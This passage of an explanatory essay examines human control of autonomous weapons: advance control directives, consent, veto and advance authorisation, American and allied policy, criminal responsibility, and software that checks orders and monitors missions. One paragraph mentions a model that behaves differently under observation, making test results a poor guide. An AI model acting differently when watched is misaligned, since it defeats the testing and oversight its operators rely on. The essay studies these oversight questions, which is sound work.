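Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants commanders to do this thinking in advance and sign the result. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide. Her proposed advance control directive would govern an autonomous system when people cannot communicate with it, or when it acts too fast or too slowly for them to follow.

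She lists nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country. The directive describes the machine, the terrain and weather that suit it, and the missions it may carry out, with their limits. It sets out the applicable law and policy, the commander's goals, risk preferences and values, and who is responsible for what, from the manufacturer to any troops nearby. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records the system must keep for later review. The six limits for the drone would mostly belong under missions. The commander's goals would appear in the same document, so a reviewer could see where the limits don't match the goals.

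The commander prepares the directive with a team that includes lawyers, technologists, decision scientists and specialists in simulation and operations. They run the system through simulated missions at a pace people can follow, slowing the simulation down for a cyber weapon and speeding it up for a submarine drone that patrols for months. The commander who signs the directive needs to know the system thoroughly. More senior commanders need a summary of its main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they should bear ultimate responsibility for its deployment. The team revises the plan repeatedly before deployment and can use each mission's results in new simulations for the next directive.

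Devitt's argument about responsibility starts from the premise that people are morally responsible for an act if they decide freely, know the circumstances and are able to act as they intend. An officer with eight tracks and twenty seconds hardly knows the circumstances, and may be blamed for a failure of the whole system. A commander who has spent weeks on simulations can meet all three conditions when signing. She argues that responsibility can last from then until the strike, just as people who plant a garden feel responsible for the harvest six months later. But commanders who received only part of the relevant information would not be responsible in this sense, much as a patient's directive loses validity if the doctors withheld important facts.

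Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent, advance care directives, has limits. Directives have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but there is plenty of evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations are thorough enough to cover the possibilities. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that the machine will not revise the agreement.

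The restriction helps, but the constancy may not be an advantage. Much of the trouble in hospitals comes from changes in the patient's condition, and a doctor or relative can still interpret the directive at the bedside. Nobody can do that for the drone in the hills. Its commander can know what kinds of situation it may meet, so it is fair to hold the commander responsible if it mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher, but much less fair if it meets a situation that nobody simulated. The analogy also fails on consent, because patients sign for themselves and the villagers have not agreed to anything.

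### What the conditions cannot hold

The law of war prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The drone's 5% limit covers only the harm, so it is the same whether the launcher is about to fire on a ferry with 600 people aboard or is empty and on its way to a repair shop. The staff could set different limits for the two cases, but they would still be deciding how much harm the advantage would justify before knowing the facts. Devitt notes that the law makes proportionality the commander's own judgement in the circumstances, and that courts assess it by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done.

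Surrender is difficult for a different reason, since it depends on what people mean by their actions. A launcher crew that climbs out and walks away may be surrendering, taking cover or going to fetch another missile. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that algorithms perceive patterns and not context, and that autonomous weapons cannot recognise surrender or even tell a combatant from a child. The claim about children is probably too sweeping, because a camera can often distinguish them from adults by size. Her claim about surrender is more convincing, because the same movement can have opposite meanings.

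Circumstances may also change after the launch. A ceasefire might begin at noon, or families who missed the bus might camp inside the box. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, points out that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances or information change. It adds that relying on an autonomous weapon may sometimes satisfy this duty, while other cases may require a lot of direct human involvement. The Committee itself has since taken a stricter position, calling for human supervision and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

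These objections apply more to some weapons than to others. A ship's defences against incoming missiles can operate for a few minutes over open sea, where there are few civilians and the missiles carry no one who could surrender, so conditions written in advance leave out little that matters. They leave out far more when a weapon operates for twelve hours in hills with villages. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse, so a gap in the conditions does not by itself show that a person would do better.

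### Opaque machines and bounded tasks

The discussion so far assumes that the software does what its conditions describe. Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, doubts that anyone can verify this. In his MIT Technology Review article *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War*, Maoz (2026) calls human oversight an illusion because nobody really understands the inner workings of AI. He describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the weapon fires. He therefore calls for research into interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs.

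Two hypothetical programs both put the same warehouse at the top of the target list. One has detected signs of a launcher there. The other has learned from past campaigns that missile fire drops after strikes that block roads, and the warehouse stands beside the evacuation route. An analyst who sees only the list would approve both proposals, although the second works against the commander's purpose.

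*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, objects that current models are statistical systems without intentions, so looking for intentions may be a category error. It recommends dividing the work among small programs with narrow tasks and measuring how often each one fails. One might estimate civilian harm, another flag reference images older than the target's last confirmed status, and a third compare a proposal with the rules of engagement. Each would have to outperform the existing human process under realistic and hostile conditions before anyone used it. The reply argues that a check on the age of images would probably have flagged the school at Minab, which analysts, lawyers and commanders had approved as a target.

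On this view, approval doesn't require understanding the machine's reasoning. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile need not understand its guidance algorithm, but must know how well it performs, how it typically fails and the rules for its use. Accountability then rests on the decision to deploy a system with known error rates.

This is convincing for a program that compares dates, since people can check whether an image is out of date and count the program's mistakes. It also gives the staff a better source for their probabilities than the drone's own confidence. But the error rates apply only if the program performs in war as it did in the tests. The reply cautions against calling a model deceptive when it behaves differently under observation. Whether or not that word is right, such a difference would make the test results a poor guide, and interpretability research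 might reveal it before the program is used in a strike.

The Tomahawk comparison is also limited because people have chosen the missile's target before the officer authorises the launch. Software that ranks forty buildings makes part of that choice, and there may be no agreed correct ranking to test it against. Whether destroying the launcher is worth a crater in the evacuation road depends on how much weight the commander gives to each. If the analyst cannot see the software's weights, a low error rate at recognising launchers will not show whether the commander would agree with those weights.

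## Consent, veto and advance authorisation

The commander approved the drone's six conditions before it took off, and no one has to approve anything after that. At the battery, an officer approves each shot, but a change of setting would leave the officer able only to veto shots. A person has given some form of approval in each case, but the arrangements differ in what that person could examine beforehand and in what the weapon does if the person does not respond.

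### What happens when nobody answers

Under consent, the officer sees a proposal with a red symbol, the label "hostile, 90%" and a clock. The battery holds its fire if the officer doesn't answer, whether because they are on the phone to an airport, watching another track or asleep, or because the data link has failed. Consent catches an error when information the software lacks, such as a ferry's position, reaches the officer in time. It doesn't catch a wrong label that looks plausible, and it doesn't help when the software fails to flag an object, because the officer then receives no proposal.

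Under veto, the screen can look the same, but the clock counts down to the launch. The officer can catch the same errors as under consent but has to be sure of them sooner. If the officer suspects that the object is a business jet and at 45 seconds is still waiting for the airport to confirm it, that doubt prevents the shot under consent, but under veto the battery fires anyway. An enemy who jams the link also prevents the officer from stopping an attack.

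*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) gives the Phalanx gun as an example of veto. The US Navy mounts it on ships to destroy incoming missiles. The gun finds, tracks and engages targets by itself, but an operator can abort the engagement. It is unclear whether an operator of the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that South Korea has reportedly placed on its border with the North, must approve each shot or can only stop it.

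Under advance authorisation, the commander never sees the target, only a map, a list of target types and perhaps some test results. The commander can take days to study these with lawyers and engineers, which is enough time to find foreseeable errors, such as a box that overlaps the coast road. If the commander does nothing after the launch, the mission continues until it reaches its limits, even if the situation changes in the meantime. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation covers single tanks that may have belonged to it.

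Silence under consent is safe for whoever is inside the object, but it isn't safe for the port if the object is a missile. Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the software labels 100 tracks "hostile, 90%" and is well calibrated, so 90 are missiles and ten are civil aircraft. The officer has time to examine 60 of them, with the same mix. For comparison, a commander who relies on advance authorisation has forbidden fire at anything slower than 150 metres a second, which rules out seven of the civil aircraft and five of the missiles. The battery then fires at the following:

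| Form of approval | If the officer judges every examined track correctly | If the officer always agrees with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 54 missiles, no civil aircraft | 54 missiles, 6 civil aircraft |
| Veto | 90 missiles, 4 civil aircraft | 90 missiles, 10 civil aircraft |
| Advance authorisation with the speed limit | 85 missiles, 3 civil aircraft | 85 missiles, 3 civil aircraft |

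With a careful officer, consent leaves 36 missiles unopposed and veto kills the people in four civil aircraft. The whole difference comes from the 40 tracks the officer never reached. If there were time for all 100, the setting would not matter. A careful officer would get every one right, and one who always agrees would fire at all ten civil aircraft. Automation bias can therefore make consent no better than veto. The speed limit still protects seven civil aircraft however tired the crew is, but only because someone anticipated the need for it.

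Which default does less harm when nobody answers depends on the probability that the object is hostile and on what each mistake would cost. If a shot would stop the missile, firing is the better default when

p × M > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the probability that the object is hostile, M is the harm from a missile that gets through, and W is the harm from shooting at something harmless. If a missile would kill 50 people at the port and a mistaken shot would kill 150 in an airliner, p must be above 75%. A calibrated 90% exceeds this threshold, but a 28% label does not. A 90% label that is right only a quarter of the time, as in the Air Force test, would lead the commander to choose the wrong default.

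Operators are also most likely to stay silent when many objects arrive at once. In a massed attack most of the objects probably are missiles, which is the best argument for veto in air defence, but a lone airliner will also get the least attention then.

### What the American directive requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's directive 3000.09 is that weapons must be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not require any one form of approval, and the phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the environment in which the weapon operates.

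The rules around the phrase are more specific. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or ask the operator for further input. Displays must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will take, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But these provisions don't set a minimum decision time or specify what evidence the operator must have, so a battery that gives its officer twenty seconds to decide could probably comply.

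The form of approval matters more in the directive's rules on senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that work only by consent are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment, not people. The port battery would probably be exempt in either setting, while the drone in the hills would need both rounds of approval. The rules therefore apply the most scrutiny to weapons whose mistakes an operator will not be able to correct later.

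The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover the software that lists forty buildings for an analyst. Errors in the list may still cause more deaths than a mistaken shot from the battery.

### Revisions in 2026 and rules elsewhere

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, but a Military Times report on a congressional hearing that month still cited the 2023 text as the department's policy.

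The memorandum gives few clues about what a new version would contain. It calls for respect for the chain of command and for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A veto would fit that definition, and the memorandum does not call for consent.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June to put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also ban autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

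A House bill of 17 July, H.R. 9729, would require human "oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*. That wording would allow human judgement to come at different points. Another clause, which may matter more in practice, would require someone to verify each target against a second source not generated by AI alone, for five years. This would give the reviewer evidence from outside the software, though a second source can share the first one's errors, as repeated radar reports do.

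It is unclear how closely the department follows its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's audit office of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, without continuous monitoring the department would be slow to discover that estimates labelled 90% were no longer right nine times in ten.

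Other governments have settled on flexible wording. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and allows people to exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance. The May 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, which governments set up in 2016, refers to context-appropriate human judgement and control, but Just Security reports that governments still disagree about how to define these weapons.

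The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a non-binding text launched by the United States, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits. The training is meant to help them make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This aim is reasonable, but training may achieve less than the declaration implies. Coco cites research in which pilots trusted automated systems too much even after learning that the systems could fail.

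### When a person has to judge

None of these texts settles whether someone must judge each attack separately. The best case for requiring it is an incident that opened the September hearing, as Military Times retells it. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. They were armed and shooting in a war zone, so they would have met almost any condition for attack that a staff could have written the day before.

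Software can also fail where people would not. A good test record shows how often a system is right, but not whether it is right about a particular car. If twenty drones carry the same faulty target file, they may all make the same mistake before anyone hears of it, whereas a person reviewing each attack might stop the rest after the first. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons.

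Ellison, however, was close enough to see a man's face. An operator who sees a yellow box in a video feed has far less to go on. Ellison's example supports judgement by someone who can perceive more than the machine does, and requiring an operator's approval doesn't guarantee that the operator can.

*Human Judgment at Machine Speed* argues for exercising human judgment before the final moments of an attack. Eric Wesley, a retired American general, wrote it with Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. They imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a defined area for one hour, with set confidence thresholds, abort procedures and a record of every action. The commander has then already decided where, when and against whom to use force. Wesley and Poynton ask what a second person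 would add by clicking "approve" in the final second, perhaps after 18 hours awake and under fire, with no time for an independent review.

They also argue from consistency. The House bill exempts missile defences because some threats move too fast for a person to approve each shot. Anyone who accepts this exemption accepts that human judgement can come earlier, and must then say which other missions allow this. They would match the requirements to the risk, with the strictest requirements for direct human review in populated areas and wherever a system selects people as targets, and more autonomy against clearly defined military equipment in a bounded area.

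This is persuasive for a warship under missile attack. Their evidence that machines recognise targets better than people is weaker. They cite a retired general's recollection that a soldier who identified 80% of vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8%. This compares a pass mark with a test result, and neither figure comes from combat. Even 98.8% may not be enough where targets are rare. If ten of 1,000 vehicles were enemy tanks, a system that classified both tanks and other vehicles with 98.8% accuracy would flag about ten tanks and twelve other vehicles.

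In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that human approval can be empty even in decision-support systems, where a person always makes the final decision. Their main example is Israel's use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza, as reported by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Anonymous sources told the magazines that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target, mainly to check that it was a man. These claims rest on unnamed sources and concern one army, but they show how a rule of consent can remain formally in force with almost no review.

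Reviewers also have an incentive to accept the software's proposals, because they take the blame if an override goes wrong but can blame the software if they accept a bad proposal. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want meaningful human control to cover the whole process, with reviewers able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered judgement about its advice, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and reject what they don't accept. Amoroso and colleagues propose displays and procedures that suit human limits and slow people down before high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities along the chain of command, and training in scepticism towards the software. They do not test these measures, so it is unclear how much control the measures would restore.

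Witnesses at the September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, raised the same worry. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm. She also said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. This was expert opinion rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the table above, in which an officer who always agrees adds nothing to the software's accuracy.

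Wesley and Poynton would accept much of this, since they too regard a hurried click as a ritual. They conclude that armies should move the judgement to an earlier stage, whereas Amoroso and colleagues want to restore the conditions for judging at every stage. Who is right in a given case depends largely on facts that armies could establish:

- **What the reviewer knows.** A final review is worth having if the reviewer has information that the software lacks, and time to use it. An army can test this by planting wrong proposals in exercises and counting how many the crew rejects, along with how many correct ones. Mysyshyn asked for testing under realistic time pressure.
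- **How fast the scene changes.** An hour against tanks in an empty desert leaves little room for surprises, and twelve hours in hills with villages leaves a lot.
- **How accurate the weapons are in war.** Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of thousands of strikes. Without such data, nobody can show that a bounded weapon makes fewer mistakes than a tired operator, or more.
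- **Who sets the deadline.** A missile gives the officer at the port 120 seconds at most, whatever headquarters wants. A reviewer with a daily quota of buildings is in a hurry because a superior chose the quota.

Who sets the deadline seems to matter most for policy. When the enemy sets it, requiring someone to approve every shot may lead to deaths without producing a real review, and limits written in advance are often the better protection. Commanders can give reviewers more time when headquarters sets the deadline, for example through a proposed minimum delay before firing, so the argument that there is no time to judge each attack is much weaker. Mobile launchers fall in between because the enemy may move them before a careful review is finished.

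Better data would not end the whole dispute, because some people hold that a machine should never make the final decision to kill, even if it would make fewer mistakes. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets in May that humans must make decisions over life and death. Wesley and Poynton admit they share the unease about leaving such decisions to machines, but reply that a deadly mistake by a person is no better than one by a machine.

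### Whether a misled operator commits a crime

Coco, who teaches law at the University of Essex, considers a drone patrolling a war zone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. The operator either approves the drone's request to open fire (consent) or does not stop an attack the drone has already begun (veto). In both cases, the operator trusted the drone too much and should have recognised the error.

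Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, the operator would usually not be guilty of a war crime. A prosecutor would first have to show that the operator directed an attack, which is probably easier if the operator approved it than if the operator merely failed to veto it. The crime of intentionally attacking civilians then requires intent and knowledge. Some of the Court's judgments have interpreted this requirement flexibly, but the accused must at least have been aware that there were civilians in the target area. Automation bias therefore tends to protect the operator, since sincere trust in the label that the car was military is evidence that the operator didn't know otherwise.

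The crime of causing excessive incidental harm is also hard to prove in such a case, because the accused must actually have judged the harm to be excessive. An operator who recognises the machine's error and deliberately lets the attack go ahead cannot use this defence.

One proposal would extend "knowledge" to wilful blindness, in which people realise something is very probably true and avoid confirming it so they can deny knowing. As of Coco's article, the Court had not adopted this reading in any judgment. Even a wilfully blind operator might lack the intent to attack civilians.

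The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard, recklessness, for attacks on civilians. A reckless person foresees that a result is possible and goes ahead anyway. This could cover an operator whose system had mislabelled two cars that week, but not one who had no reason to doubt the system. An operator who has taken the kind of course the Political Declaration asks for will find it harder to claim that an error was unforeseeable, although a general warning that machines make mistakes may not be enough for a court.

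Commanders may know things that operators don't. If one in ten entries on a list of 1,000 targets is wrong, no analyst can tell which ones from the error rate alone, but whoever orders strikes on the whole list can expect about 100 wrong ones. The reports on Gaza put the Israeli software's error rate at roughly that level. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a state that accepts a near certainty of wrong strikes breaks the rules on distinction and proportionality, and that individuals may be criminally responsible where the conduct amounts to a war crime. A prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular commander knew, and could look for evidence in a signed advance control directive of the kind Devitt proposes.

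## Software that checks a planned action against orders

The drone's six conditions and the directives that Devitt wants commanders to sign protect people only if something checks the weapon's planned action against them. Two research groups have built software to do this. An American group writes orders for unmanned vessels that may be out of contact for long periods, and a Canadian group's software guides drone crews through the steps before a strike.

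### Orders as goals and constraints

*Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, describes mission orders that both people and robots can read. The orders are meant to give a commander confidence that a vessel will do what it is told and nothing it is forbidden to do. A person does the moral reasoning while writing the order, and the software makes the vessel follow it. The project's engineers chose this approach over building a machine that reasons about ethics.

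The engineers copied the structure from a submarine's crew. A top-level program does the captain's job of choosing the next goal. A middle level, like the watch officers, turns a goal such as "search Area A" into a series of movements, and a bottom level moves the rudders and reads the sensors. The top level needs to know only how each goal ended. There are three possibilities: success, failure, or an exception, which means that the vessel was about to break a constraint. The whole order is then a function:

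δ(goal, outcome) = next goal

A mission with five goals needs 15 entries. People whose task fails can radio for guidance or improvise, but the vessel may be unable to do either, so whoever writes the order has to fill in every entry before launch.

### One mission from order to execution

The school has put five missions online: rescuing a sailor overboard, tracking lifeboats, defending a merchant ship against pirates, and two versions of a mission involving a hospital ship and an electronic decoy. The method is easiest to see in an older, unarmed mission that the engineers used to develop it, in which an unmanned submarine searches two areas, takes an environmental sample and meets another vehicle.

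| Goal | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet the other vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort |

The order adds six constraints. Throughout the mission, the submarine must navigate accurately enough, have all its safety equipment working and be able to detect ships within 5,000 m. It must keep at least 1,000 m away from any ship it detects. During the first four goals, it must also stay 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 m deep. Its mission equipment must work during the first three goals.

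Before the launch, an engineer can rehearse the order by playing the part of the submarine. The program displays the first goal, the engineer types in how it ended, and the program displays the next one. If the engineer reports an exception during the first search, the program skips the sample and the second search and goes to the rendezvous. If goals could only succeed or fail, the table would allow 18 different runs. With exceptions as a third outcome, there are still fewer than a hundred, so a person can try them all. This works only because the engineers forbid loops in the top-level order.

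In one simulated run with no person playing the submarine, the submarine searches Area A, fails to get its sample and goes straight to the recovery position without searching Area B. The table prescribes this, but a commander might wonder why a missing sample should cancel the second search. The rehearsal reveals the problem while there is still time to change the entry.

The searches are harder to test. The middle-level program moves the submarine from one patch to the next and backs out of dead ends, so it contains loops, and nobody can test it on every possible seabed. The engineers therefore set a time limit. A search that exceeds it counts as a failure, and the top-level order already has an entry for failed searches.

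### Checking the order for consistency

The software first checks that an order is well formed, with every goal and branch in its proper place. It then breaks the order into single statements, such as "Goal 2 follows Goal 1 after success", and runs queries on them. The Naval Postgraduate School has published queries that list every goal with its branches, find the first goal, and look for goals that lead back to themselves.

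These queries would find a loop but not a missing constraint. An order that omitted the rule about staying 1,000 m from ships would still pass. The school leaves it to future queries to check whether a mission contains the ethical constraints it needs. In a 2022 workshop abstract, members of the project claimed that their method ensures compliance with ethical constraints, but the published queries don't support that yet.

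The engineers also want the commander to approve the same text that the vessel executes, so that its meaning cannot change between approval and execution. That would remove one source of error in the drone's order in the hills, which staff officers translated from a paragraph into numbers. But someone still has to turn the commander's purpose into goals and constraints, and no query can show whether they did it well.

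### Where the vessel has to ask a person

The project's position is that people must remain in charge of lethal force, so its design includes a type of constraint that requires human intervention before a task can go ahead. The submarine's order contains no such constraint, so the submarine does not need human approval before it acts.

An order for an armed vessel could include a separate goal such as "ask the commander for permission to fire". The goal would succeed if the commander agrees, fail if the commander refuses, and raise an exception if no answer arrives in time. If the entry for the exception is "hold fire", the vessel can fire only with the commander's consent, whereas if it is "fire", the commander has only a veto. The method requires the author of the order to choose between these, which is an advantage over orders that don't cover a broken radio link.

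### What the project has demonstrated

The engineers tested their submarines at sea before they introduced constraints. In the 1990s they ran missions with Phoenix, an unmanned submarine 1.8 m long, first in a tank and then in Monterey Bay. Its larger successor, Aries, carried out missions in the open ocean. Neither submarine had the third outcome, because the engineers had not yet thought of it. The trials showed that a small submarine can follow a list of goals, but they did not test whether it would respect a constraint.

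The engineers have demonstrated the constraints in simulation, including in a combat model that the US Army and Marine Corps use for studies. In a 2020 briefing, the Naval Postgraduate School said its next steps still included large-scale virtual tests of whether vessels follow both orders and constraints, and certification through field experiments.

### Monitors and previews

The submarine's constraints need a run-time monitor, a program that compares the state estimate with the limits in the order during the mission. The Pentagon's directive makes such a program hard to avoid, because a weapon that cannot keep to its limits can stop or ask its operator only if something on board detects the problem. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the 2012 version of the directive set a limit on time but not on area. He also notes that the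 testing requirement has since been loosened, from having to "ensure" compliance to having to "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

A monitor has to act before the vessel breaks a limit, so it depends on the predicted state. Suppose a ship is heading straight for the submarine. To stay 1,000 m clear, the submarine must turn away, on the best possible course, when the ship is still at a distance of

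D = 1,000 m × V ÷ v

Here V is the ship's speed and v is the submarine's lower speed. If the submarine can do 2 m/s and the ship does 6 m/s, the submarine has to turn when the ship is 3,000 m away. If the ship is really doing 9 m/s but the monitor's estimate is still 6 m/s, the monitor will apply the rule correctly to the wrong speed, the submarine will still turn at 3,000 m, and the ship will pass about 670 m away.

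If a ship is moving at 12 m/s, the submarine would have to turn when the ship is 6,000 m away, but the order only requires it to detect ships within 5,000 m. The submarine may therefore be unable to obey both constraints unless it is allowed to dive out of the way. A consistency check does not detect this because the constraints don't contradict each other. A preview of the outcome can reveal the problem before launch if it includes a fast enough ship.

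The project's engineers use a simulator that models the vessel and its surroundings, displays the mission on a map, and reports on each goal as it ends. In 2020 a collaborator wrote a program that automatically runs through the variations of a mission. He also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-3, to see what situations it would generate. Some were outlandish. Such situations may be useful in a rehearsal, since the people who write an order can only prepare for what occurs to them, but the game doesn't show how likely they are.

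At a 2022 workshop, Peggy Wu and colleagues described a more ambitious kind of preview, in which an AI system simulates its possible actions and describes their outcomes so that people can score them by ethical criteria. Their example was a sea rescue based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. They said the work was ongoing.

### APWE, a checklist that can block a strike

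Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, developed a program called the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement (APWE) for crews who operate armed drones from the ground. In earlier simulator trials, crew members lost track of the situation and attacked targets without considering the rules of engagement or the law of war.

*IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) divides an attack into ten steps, starting when the crew has found a person who may be a target. The crew completes a checklist to confirm who the person is, then asks the tasking authority, a superior outside the crew, for permission to use force. If the authority agrees, the crew plans the strike and estimates the harm to civilians. It then needs a second permission, to release the weapon. Somebody has to keep watching the target throughout.

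APWE takes in the crew's checklists, the tasking authority's answers, data on the available aircraft and weapons, and a stored set of laws, rules of engagement and procedures. It puts out:

- a status board that shows everyone which steps are complete
- checklists that change with the mission, for example when the crew has to break off watching a suspect to help soldiers under fire
- warnings about civilians or friendly troops who might be hit
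- a finding on whether the planned strike complies with the stored rules

If the strike does not comply, APWE blocks the weapon and suggests an alternative, such as a non-lethal one, to the tasking authority. The tasking authority can also send a request back with the incomplete or inadequate items marked. People decide whether to attack, but the crew cannot release the weapon until the steps are complete.

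This division of work is sensible because a tired crew can easily forget that the second permission hasn't arrived, while software can reliably detect that it is missing. The developers also recognised a risk of automation bias. Crews used to prompts may hesitate when something happens and no prompt appears, and they may forget the procedures they need when the system is down.

### The exercise in Australia

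APWE's main test was Autonomous Warrior 2018, a three-week exercise in Australia. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists Australia, Britain, the United States, New Zealand and Canada as the participating countries. The researchers built APWE into a larger system that one operator used to control unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, at sea and under water.

Seven military experts judged the system. In the live trials, they watched an experienced operator direct real and simulated vehicles through three scenarios. In the simulated trials, they took turns as the operator, defending a site against intruders. They rated the system from 1 to 7 on seven aspects of trust, such as reliability and safety, once after their own turn and once at the end. The evaluators also collected data on workload, situational awareness and performance.

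All these ratings applied to the system as a whole. The exercise combined prototypes from several countries, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators could not assess each one separately. For APWE itself, they report questionnaire answers and debriefing remarks. Four of the seven experts named it among the system's three main strengths. One liked that "it doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", and another called it the most trustworthy part of the system.

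The results therefore consist of users' opinions. Hou and colleagues do not report how many mistaken or unlawful strikes the operators proposed, how many of those APWE stopped, or how many proper strikes it held up. Their conclusion that the exercise "clearly demonstrated" APWE's effectiveness is too strong for favourable comments from seven people, especially as two of the three authors work for the agency that developed it. They do say that the model of trust behind the design needs further validation. The exercise was also not meant to measure error rates. In *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) write that the research programme's mission was to "enhance, demonstrate and evaluate" military utility, which doesn't require planting errors and counting them.

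A test that plants errors in proposed actions should include two kinds. Some proposals would lack a permission or use a weapon the rules forbid. Others would meet every procedural requirement but target the wrong building. If half the crews worked with APWE and half without it, comparing their errors would show what it adds. APWE would probably stop nearly all the procedural errors, because they are visible in the data it holds, but there is little reason to expect it to stop attacks on the wrong building.

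### Checking rules and checking facts

Suppose the staff at the port enter a building into a program like APWE. The building used to be a barracks and is now a school, much as the school at Minab had once been part of a military compound, but their database still lists it as a barracks with no civilians inside. The program compares this entry with the order. The order permits attacks on barracks, the expected harm to civilians is zero, and both permissions are on file, so the program reports that the strike complies with the rules.

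That report is correct given what the program was told, so a programmer has no fault to repair. A stricter limit on civilian harm would not help either, because a report of zero harm would pass any limit. The submarine's order works the same way, since its top-level program accepts "success" from a sonar, a simulator or an engineer at a keyboard and moves on to the next goal whether or not the report is true.

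The program would have approved the building whether it was a barracks or a school, so its approval is no evidence of which it is. Suppose 1,000 entries are all listed as barracks and 2% are really schools. The rule check passes all 1,000, including the 20 schools. Now an analyst looks at a new satellite image of each building. The analyst spots signs of a school, such as a playground, at 80% of the schools, and believes there are such signs at 5% of the barracks. That flags 16 schools and 49 barracks. Four schools remain among the 935 buildings that pass, or about 0.4%. (All these rates are invented.)

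An analyst who checked the entry against the old image it was based on would add a second signature but little evidence, just as a data link adds no evidence when it repeats a radar's own reading. The evidence has to come from another source and be more recent than any likely change. Even a new image may be useless if it shows only the roof, because a school and a barracks can have the same kind of roof.

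A rule check takes a fraction of a second because the order and the state estimate are already in the computer. For a fact check, someone has to send a drone, find a recent photograph or telephone a person who knows the street, and any of these may fail. The result is often "cannot tell", which can't be recorded on a checklist with only yes and no boxes. The order should therefore state what happens in that case, as the submarine's order does for an exception. Someone also has to re-examine the 49 barracks that the analyst wrongly flagged, or commanders will soon learn to ignore the flags.

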